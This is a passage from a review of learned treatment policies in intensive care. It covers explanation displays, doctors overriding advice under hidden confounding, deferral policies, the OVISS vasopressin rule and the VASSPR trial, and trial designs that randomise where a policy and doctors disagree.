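On a seven-point scale, clinicians rated the advice 0.83 points more useful with the chart of measurements than with text alone. They also rated cases about one point harder with the ranked list than with no advice. Because the displays always appeared in the same order, growing familiarity with the system could explain some of these differences.

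The chart explained why the model had placed a patient in a particular group, but not why it recommended a particular dose. One doctor tried to work out why the chart listed blood urea nitrogen and not central venous pressure. Other objections came from how the developers had divided up doses and time. When the system recommended 75 ml of fluid over four hours, one clinician compared it to "sprinkling water on her". Several clinicians would not commit to a risky treatment for four hours without checking on the patient during that time.

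### Conflicting explanations and layered displays

Two explanation methods can give different reasons for the same output. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units about this problem, using an alert that predicts patient deterioration up to eight hours ahead. In one scenario, one method's top factor matched the vital sign that triggered the alarm, but none of the other method's factors did.

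Participants were not very concerned about the conflict as long as the alert was right. This is reasonable for an alert, which a nurse can respond to by examining the patient, but less reassuring for treatment advice, which is hard to verify. The scenarios also included only correct predictions. One senior doctor would use such a system to decide which patients to see first, but added, "I do not trust it to tell me what dose of drug to use".

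Reading explanations also takes clinicians' time. *An Explanation User Interface for Artificial Intelligence–Supported Mechanical Ventilation Optimization for Clinicians* (Jung, Zerlik and colleagues, 2026) presents mock-up screens that explain ventilator advice at two levels of detail. The first level shows how certain the advice is and warns of unusual input values. The second lists the available inputs, ranks their influence and gives simplified rules.

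Four resident doctors and four intensive care nurses tried the screens in group sessions. Both groups liked the first level. The doctors also found the second level useful, but the nurses thought it was too detailed. The study was an early design exercise and did not measure decisions.

### When overriding corrects the model

A doctor may override a recommendation because of a fact that the model lacks. Eleven of the 24 clinicians in the study by Sivaraman and colleagues said they would want to examine the patient before deciding, for example by raising the patient's legs or using ultrasound to see whether more fluid would help. Others wanted to know how ill the patient looked.

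Suppose 1,000 patients share a recorded state, and half have mottled skin, which the record omits. A drug cuts deaths from 60% to 40% among patients with mottled skin but raises them from 10% to 20% among the others. Doctors give it to 80% of patients with mottled skin and 20% of the others. In the records, 36% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients died, so a policy learned from them would withhold the drug from everyone.

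| Who receives the drug | Deaths |
|---|---|
| Nobody (the learned policy) | 35% |
| Everybody | 30% |
| Patients chosen by doctors, as in the records | 28% |
| All patients with mottled skin and no others | 25% |

If doctors always followed the learned policy, deaths would rise from 28% to 35%. If they overrode it for every patient with mottled skin, deaths would fall to 25%.

Removing confounding from the training data would not be enough to beat these doctors. A perfect randomised trial that did not record skin colour would correctly show that treating everybody is better than treating nobody, but 30% of patients would die if everybody were treated. *Optimal sequential decision-making with initiation regimes* (Laurendeau, Sarvet and Stensrud, 2026) makes the general point that clinicians with relevant extra information can outperform the best policy that uses only recorded information.

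None of the experiments above tested whether doctors override advice for the right reasons. Sivaraman and colleagues gave participants roughly the same information the model had, and participants who wanted to examine the patient could not. A direct test would give half the doctors a relevant fact that the model lacks, then compare how often each half override the model's advice.

Such a test could also compare explanations. A ranking of influential measurements cannot include skin colour if the model never received it, but a complete list of inputs, like the one in the ventilation display, would at least let a doctor notice the omission.

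### Offering several treatments

A system can leave room for the doctor's knowledge by recommending several treatments of similar value. Tang, Modi and colleagues (2020) call this a set-valued policy in *Clinician-in-the-Loop Decision Making*. The set for state s is

π(s) = {a : Q^π(s, a) ≥ (1 − ζ)V*(s)},

where V*(s) is the value of the best possible policy and ζ is the share of that value the hospital is willing to give up. If the best value is 80 and ζ is 0.05, the set contains every treatment with a value of at least 76. The doctor can then choose among them based on side effects, available equipment or the patient's wishes.

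Q^π is calculated as if the doctor will pick the worst treatment in every later set. If each set were instead calculated as if the doctor will always pick the best treatment later, a doctor could lose 5% at each of 18 decisions over a long stay and end up with only 40% of the best value. Tang and colleagues proved that a policy meeting their definition always exists when rewards are never negative and patients cannot return to an earlier state. On MIMIC sepsis data, their algorithm found groups of doses with similar estimated values.

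Offering doctors a set of treatments works better for accommodating preferences than for dealing with confounding, because the values that determine the set may be confounded. In the mottled skin example, with a reward of 100 for survival and 0 for death, the records give values of 80 for withholding the drug and 64 for giving it. The set would include the drug only if ζ were at least 0.2. With a smaller ζ, a doctor who saw only the set would have no sign that the drug was a serious option.

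### Leaving some decisions to the doctor

A system can also decline to give advice when the doctor is likely to do better. The diuretic policy described in the previous section gave no advice when the choice seemed to make little difference. Gao and Yin (2023), in *Confounding-Robust Deferral Policy Learning*, instead train a system to defer because of possible hidden confounding. The system learns both a treatment policy and a rule that sends each patient to the policy or to a doctor.

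If the hidden information were known, the system would send a patient to the doctor whenever

expected loss under the doctor < expected loss under the policy.

The doctor's expected loss can include a penalty for the doctor's time. Because the information is hidden, the system assumes a limit, Γ, on its influence and compares the policy's worst-case result within that limit with the recorded results of doctors' own decisions.

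In the mottled skin example, Γ = 4 is large enough to account for the real confounding. The worst-case death rate is then 60% if everybody receives the drug and 50% if nobody does, compared with 28% under the doctors. The system would therefore defer to the doctors and avoid the harm that the learned policy would cause.

Gao and Yin tested the method on data from the International Stroke Trial, using three simulated doctors with different amounts of hidden information. With Γ set correctly, their systems did better than the doctors or an algorithm alone. But Gao and Yin programmed the simulated doctors to use the hidden information to improve their choices. Real doctors may also act on habit or a shortage of beds, and they may choose differently once a system starts sending them only some of the patients.

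A doctor's intended treatment can also inform an algorithm. According to *Intervention effects based on potential benefit* (2024), the treatment a patient would ordinarily receive is a proxy for unmeasured confounders. In the paper's example, learning that a doctor plans to give a drug raises the chance that the patient has mottled skin from 50% to 80%.

Laurendeau and colleagues use this information in what they call an initiation regime. The doctor chooses the treatment until the algorithm's choices are expected to do better. The algorithm then takes over, taking the doctor's earlier choices into account. The switch can come at a different time for each patient, or never. The best regime of this kind does at least as well as the doctor alone or the ordinary optimal policy alone, because it can also never switch or switch at the start.

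The algorithm stops requesting the doctor's choice soon after it takes over treatment decisions. Laurendeau and colleagues argue that once doctors' intentions no longer affect treatment, doctors have little reason to state them carefully or even think about them. Using ordinary records to learn when the algorithm should take over also requires assumptions about confounding, so they propose modified trials that record intended treatments. Their example, a trial of back pain treatment with 630 patients, did not record what doctors would have recommended.

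Hospitals could record doctors' planned doses without giving an algorithm control. In the simulated ward, doctors entered these doses before seeing the advice. If a hospital did the same and the doctor kept the final decision, the plan would still matter and the doctor would have a reason to state it honestly.

### Overriding good advice

Doctors can also reject advice that would have helped. In the simulated ward, they stopped 29% of safe recommendations, which suggests that this could be common. The figure is not an error rate, though, because "safe" meant only that a dose was not dangerous, and nobody knew which dose was best. The doctors also had good reason to be cautious, since they knew that the system had not been tested prospectively.

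Clinical training can lead doctors to reject reasonable recommendations. In the study by Sivaraman and colleagues, eight clinicians expected the system to follow sepsis guidelines. One rejected a recommendation partly because "we never jump straight to vasopressors". The ARISE FLUIDS trial has since found similar outcomes with earlier vasopressors and less fluid, so recommending vasopressors early did not in itself make the advice bad.

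In the mottled skin example, suppose a trial had established that every patient should get the drug, and doctors overrode that recommendation for a random half of patients. Deaths would rise from 30% to 32.5%. Overriding helps when doctors do it for the right patients, and the overall override rate does not show whether they did.

The experiments are better evidence of how doctors react to advice than of how often they would override it in practice. In the prescribing experiment and the simulated ward, doctors made one decision per patient and never saw the result, so they could not give some fluid, watch the response and reconsider. They had no other patients waiting, and their decisions could not harm anyone. The participants in the simulated ward came mostly through one local hospital trust, and those in the think-aloud study worked for one American academic hospital system.

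Asking doctors for a brief reason when they override a recommendation would help distinguish overrides that correct it from those made out of habit. If a doctor enters "mottled skin", researchers can test that reason against later outcomes, and the record gains a confounder it lacked. But if doctors give reasons only when they disagree, skin colour will still be missing for most patients, and researchers cannot assume that those patients' skin looked normal.

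## Testing learned policies in hospitals

A randomised trial can show whether following a learned policy helps patients, because it assigns them at random to care with or without the policy. Most learned policies have been tested only on old records, but the timing of vasopressin in septic shock has also been studied in a randomised trial. Doctors may add this drug when norepinephrine, the usual first vasopressor, does not raise blood pressure enough, but they disagree about when to start it. In 2025 researchers published a rule, learned from records, for when to start vasopressin, and in 2026 a randomised trial reported whether starting it earlier saves lives.

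### A learned rule for starting vasopressin

*Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (OVISS; Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) used records of 14,453 patients in septic shock who were already receiving norepinephrine. The researchers trained their model on 3,608 patients from five California hospitals. They tested it on 628 others from those hospitals and on 10,217 from three outside sources: MIMIC-IV, eICU and 18 Pennsylvania hospitals.

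The researchers divided each stay into one-hour steps, for up to 120 hours. The state combined fixed facts, such as age and other illnesses, with 14 features updated every hour, including blood pressure, lactate, SOFA score and norepinephrine dose. The only decision was whether to start vasopressin, so the rule does not cover dose or when to stop.

The algorithm was fitted Q-iteration, a form of Q-learning for fixed datasets. The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, an appraisal for intensive care doctors, objects that nothing penalised the model for choosing actions clinicians had never taken in a similar state. Extrapolation error could therefore have affected the rule.

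The reward subtracted 20 points for death and added 1 for each hour survived. It also added 3 points for a falling SOFA score and 1 each for falling lactate, recovering blood pressure and a lower norepinephrine dose. As The Bottom Line points out, a patient who left intensive care after 24 hours would get the same survival score as one who died there after 44 hours. Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *ABC'S of AI*, add that the small rewards can add up to more than the penalty for death.

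The point for reducing norepinephrine is a particular concern because a policy could earn it by starting vasopressin, even if the drug had no effect on survival. Trials have confirmed that vasopressin lets doctors use less norepinephrine, but not that it saves lives overall.

The table compares the rule with what clinicians did in the three outside datasets. The last four rows are medians at the time vasopressin started.

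| | Clinicians | OVISS rule |
|---|---|---|
| Patients started on vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
| Hours since shock began | 5 | 4 |
| Norepinephrine dose (µg/kg per minute) | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| SOFA score | 9 | 7 |
| Lactate (mmol/l) | 3.6 | 2.5 |

In MIMIC-IV, the rule would have started vasopressin slightly later than clinicians did (a median of 5 hours against 4). The two medians describe different groups of patients, since the rule would also have treated many who never received the drug.

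Patients whose care matched the rule had lower odds of dying in hospital (adjusted odds ratio 0.81, 95% interval 0.73 to 0.91). The rule's reward, estimated by weighted importance sampling, was also 31 points higher than the clinicians' (15 to 52). Natalie Achamallah, an intensive care specialist, said in CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in hospital mortality* that OVISS showed that "outcomes are better when vasopressin is started earlier", but did not show that reinforcement learning is better than clinicians.

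### Could confounding explain the result?

The odds ratio comes from a concordance analysis, so patients whose care matched the rule may have differed from the others in unrecorded ways. Kalimouttou and colleagues weighted patients hour by hour to adjust for recorded differences, then ran several checks for unrecorded ones.

One was an E-value of 1.46. That figure follows from the usual conversion for common outcomes, which takes the square root of the odds ratio to get a risk ratio of about 0.90, or 1.11 when inverted:

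1.11 + √(1.11 × 0.11) ≈ 1.46.

A hidden factor of that strength could explain the whole result, and one of about 1.27 could make the interval include no effect. Several missing variables could plausibly be that strong. The model had no data on the source of the infection, when doctors brought that source under control (for example by draining an abscess), antibiotic treatment, ultrasound findings, or how quickly colour returned to the skin after pressure.

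Another check was whether following the rule was associated with patients dying in an odd rather than an even hour, which treatment should not affect. The researchers found no association. This is reassuring about some errors in the analysis, but the check could hardly detect unmeasured severity of illness, which would raise deaths in odd and even hours alike.

The researchers also tested a rule of starting vasopressin two hours after shock began. They expected it to have no effect and found none (odds ratio 1.10, interval 0.94 to 1.30). This result slightly supports their method, but it fits poorly with the claim that starting earlier is better for everyone.

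The main result was sensitive to design choices. With a discount factor of 0.95 instead of 0.99, the odds ratio changed to 0.91 and its interval included 1. The association was also no longer statistically significant when the researchers used two-hour steps or weighted all parts of the reward equally.

Concordance with a policy can look beneficial when the patients whose care matches it are less sick. De Nadal (2026), in *Real-World Adherence to Vasopressin Use in Septic Shock*, examined 155 patients at a hospital whose protocol was to start vasopressin when norepinephrine reached 0.25 µg/kg per minute, and not before. Mortality was 30.6% when doctors followed the protocol and 52.6% when they did not. After adjustment, the odds of death were 2.27 times as high when doctors departed from the protocol. But a patient who never needed 0.25 and never received vasopressin counts as treated according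 to protocol, so that group would include many of the mildest cases. De Nadal warns that confounding by indication could remain.

### What earlier trials had found

Two randomised trials had already tested vasopressin in septic shock. VASST assigned 778 patients to low-dose vasopressin with norepinephrine or to norepinephrine alone, and found no overall difference in survival. VANISH, which started vasopressin earlier, found no clear benefit for survival or its main kidney outcome, although fewer patients needed dialysis or similar treatment. Murray and colleagues cite a pooled risk ratio for death of 0.95 (0.87 to 1.04) from trials of vasopressin and related drugs. They consider the benefit in OVISS larger than expected and advise caution.

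The two bodies of evidence do not directly contradict each other. The risk ratio of about 0.90 implied by OVISS lies inside the pooled interval, and the trials mostly tested whether to use vasopressin, not when to start it. In VASST, patients received the drug an average of 11.9 hours after meeting the entry criteria, according to NEJM Clinician.

VASST also provided weak evidence for earlier use. Among patients receiving less than 15 µg of norepinephrine per minute, 26.5% died within 28 days with vasopressin and 35.7% without it, according to *Modulation of the Vasopressin System in Distributive and Cardiogenic Shock*. For a 70 kg adult, that limit is about 0.21 µg/kg per minute, close to the OVISS rule's median. However, the trial did not clearly show that the effect differed between milder and more severe shock (p = 0.10). VANISH started vasopressin at a median norepinephrine dose of about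 0.16 µg/kg per minute, according to *Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock*, but found no clear survival benefit.

Early treatment can look beneficial in health records even if the drug has no effect. Patients who start vasopressin at a high norepinephrine dose have usually deteriorated further than those who start at a lower one. SCCM's *When to Press on Vasopressin in Septic Shock Patients* describes a study in which patients who started vasopressin at a norepinephrine dose of 28 µg per minute had nearly twice the odds of death of those who started at 9 µg per minute. Time since shock began made no significant difference after adjustment for severity. Starting vasopressin at a low norepinephrine dose might help, or the dose might only reflect how ill the patient had become. Kalimouttou and colleagues themselves suggest another explanation,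 that early vasopressin may be a sign of attentive doctors who also do other things well.

*Severity-stratified vasopressor-escalation strategies in septic shock* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026), another analysis of records, found no average benefit from adding vasopressin within three hours compared with giving norepinephrine alone. In the MIMIC-IV data, unadjusted mortality was 53.8% with vasopressin and 38.1% without. Adjustment reduced the difference to 1.6 percentage points, with an interval from 7.8 fewer deaths per 100 patients to 5.5 more. The researchers considered this comparison especially vulnerable to confounding by indication.

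### Randomising hospitals by the month

The VASSPR trial directly tested when to start vasopressin. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic* (Peltan, Groat and colleagues, 2025) describes a comparison of two thresholds in 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho. Staff started vasopressin when the total dose of other vasopressors reached the equivalent of either 0.1 or 0.4 µg/kg of norepinephrine per minute, depending on the strategy their hospital was using. Each hospital was randomly assigned a strategy for its first month and then switched every month. This is a cluster-crossover design, in which each hospital switches as a whole and serves as its own comparison.

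The assigned threshold appeared in the standard electronic orders, so nurses could start the drug when a patient reached it. Doctors could still start it sooner, later or not at all. The main analysis counted every patient under the strategy in force when vasopressor treatment began, whatever happened afterwards.

Randomly scheduling which threshold applies each month removes the confounding. In any month, a doctor might still give vasopressin early because a patient has mottled skin, which nobody records. But mottled skin should be about equally common in months with either threshold, because the schedule does not depend on who arrives. The trial compares patients by assigned threshold, not by the treatment they received. The schedule acts like the instruments discussed earlier, but researchers know it was random.

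If many doctors ignored the threshold, the trial would understate the difference between the two strategies. Staff also knew which strategy was in use, which could have slightly changed which patients entered the trial, because patients entered when someone ordered vasopressors for septic shock.

A randomised trial reported in the autumn of 2026 and published in JAMA found that earlier vasopressin neither lowered mortality nor improved other outcomes, according to Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Septischer Schock* (2026). Quotidiano Sanità's *Shock settico. Anticipare la vasopressina non migliora sopravvivenza e recupero* (2026) reports that the trial included 3,959 patients in 13 American hospitals, and Europa Press' *Administrar antes un medicamento para el choque séptico no mejora la supervivencia* (2026) attributes it to researchers at Intermountain Health. These details match VASSPR, which Intermountain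 sponsored.

### What the result settles about OVISS

VASSPR is a good test of the general claim that starting vasopressin earlier is better. Its upper threshold of 0.4 is close to the dose at which clinicians in the OVISS data typically started vasopressin (0.37), and its lower threshold is below the median dose at which the rule would start it (0.20). If starting earlier were much better for most patients, the trial should have shown it.

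A moderate benefit is harder to exclude. The protocol assumed that about 70% of patients would reach a norepinephrine dose of 0.1, and that 40% of those would die under the higher threshold. The odds ratio of 0.81 that OVISS estimated would reduce that 40% to about 35%, a fall of about 3.5 percentage points across all patients. The researchers planned for 2,050 patients, which would give an 80% chance of detecting a fall of 5.4 points. By simple scaling, 3,959 patients would give the same chance of detecting a fall of about 4 points. The trial could therefore have missed a benefit as large as OVISS estimated, and its confidence interval is more informative than its lack of a significant difference.

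VASSPR did not test the OVISS rule itself, which weighs lactate, organ failure and time since shock began as well as the norepinephrine dose. The rule would start vasopressin at norepinephrine doses below 0.08 in a quarter of cases and above 0.45, higher than either threshold in the trial, in another quarter. As with the fluid trial described at the start, equal average outcomes could also hide benefit for some patients and harm to others.

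The rule recommended vasopressin for 87% of patients, so much of its difference from ordinary care was more and earlier use. Earlier use has not been shown to help on average, so the rule's apparent advantage must come from choosing the right patients, from a modest benefit that the trial missed, or from bias. A new trial could separate these explanations by comparing the rule with both ordinary care and a fixed threshold for starting vasopressin.

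When the rule is used in a different hospital system, its advice may also seem early or late partly because it reflects practice where it was trained. Clinicians in the California hospitals that supplied the training data started vasopressin at a median norepinephrine dose of 0.14, compared with 0.6 in Pennsylvania.

The MIMIC-IV and eICU data came only from intensive care, but many patients go into shock in the emergency department. A patient who had already been in shock there for six hours might look like a new case on arrival in intensive care. Time since shock began was among the four inputs that most influenced the rule, so the same patient could receive different advice in the two departments. A hospital would need to check for this before using the rule in its emergency department.

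### Shadow mode and the bedside

The AI Clinician's developers are moving towards a trial in stages. The registry entry for Imperial College London's *AI Clinician XP2* describes the first stage, XP1, as a test in "shadow mode". The system produced recommendations from batches of recent patients' data, and off-duty intensive care doctors reviewed them. This let the team connect the software to live hospital records and check whether a system trained on American data would recommend unsafe doses for British patients.

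Testing a policy in shadow mode can reveal practical faults, such as a measurement that arrives late or in the wrong units, before they can hurt a patient. It cannot show whether the policy's advice helps, because the advice never affects anyone's treatment.

XP2 is meant to test whether the system can work on a busy intensive care unit, ahead of a large randomised trial that would measure patients' outcomes. The system is to run in real time on bedside computers in four intensive care units in London, with 64 participants planned, counting both doctors and patients. Only senior doctors will use it, and the study excludes patients who are not for full active treatment, which avoids one known source of confounded advice. The registry lists the study as not yet enrolling.

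*Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) tested a learned insulin-dosing system in 16 hospital patients. Their average daily blood glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/l, but there was no comparison group, and glucose often improves in hospital as diet and treatment become more regular. The study therefore shows that such a system can be used under supervision, but not that it doses better than doctors. Insulin dosing is also an easier case than sepsis treatment, because a glucose reading a few hours later shows how well a dose worked.

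### Randomising only where the policy and the doctor disagree

When a policy recommends the same treatment a doctor would choose, researchers learn nothing from assigning the patient to one or the other. They could instead ask the doctor for a plan, compare it with the policy's recommendation, and randomise the patient only if the two differ.

The mottled skin example shows how this would work. The learned policy withholds the drug from all 1,000 patients, while doctors plan to give it to 400 with mottled skin and 100 without. A coin toss then decides whether each of those 500 patients receives what the doctor planned or what the policy advised:

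| Assigned choice | Share with mottled skin | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor's plan (give the drug) | 80% | 36% |
| Policy's advice (withhold it) | 80% | 50% |

The original records made the drug look harmful, but the trial shows the opposite because both groups contain the same share of patients with mottled skin, even though nobody recorded that sign. Following the policy causes 14 extra deaths per 100 of these patients, or 7 per 100 overall. The overall figure equals the difference in death rates between the policy and the doctors in the full example.

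A trial restricted to disagreements would also need fewer patients. It would have an 80% chance of detecting the harm with about 385 patients, found by screening about 770, whereas a trial that randomised everyone would need about 1,375.

Focusing a trial on patients for whom the policy and doctors disagree helps most when disagreement is rare. The diuretic policy described earlier differed from doctors' majority choice in only two of its 60 patient states, so a trial could focus on patients in those two. A trial of the OVISS rule would gain little because disagreement is so common. Even when the rule recommended vasopressin and doctors gave it, the starting hour matched for only 14% of patients.

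When a patient's treatment involves repeated decisions, researchers can randomise between the doctor's choice and the policy's choice at one decision where they disagree, then return the patient to ordinary treatment. This measures the effect of that one choice. To test the whole policy, they need to keep the assignment for the rest of the stay, including later decisions where the doctor and the policy would have agreed.

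Hospitals can build either version into their electronic records. *Early versus standard timing of vasopressin for adults with septic shock* (VASSPR), a Cleveland Clinic pilot study, plans to use decision support software to randomise about 300 patients to earlier or later vasopressin. The same kind of software could randomise patients to receive a learned policy's advice. Consent may be harder to settle. VASSPR's ethics board waived individual consent partly because both thresholds for starting vasopressin were within normal practice and doctors could depart from them. The case for a waiver would be weaker if a policy recommended doses that clinicians rarely give. Old records also contain the least evidence about those doses.
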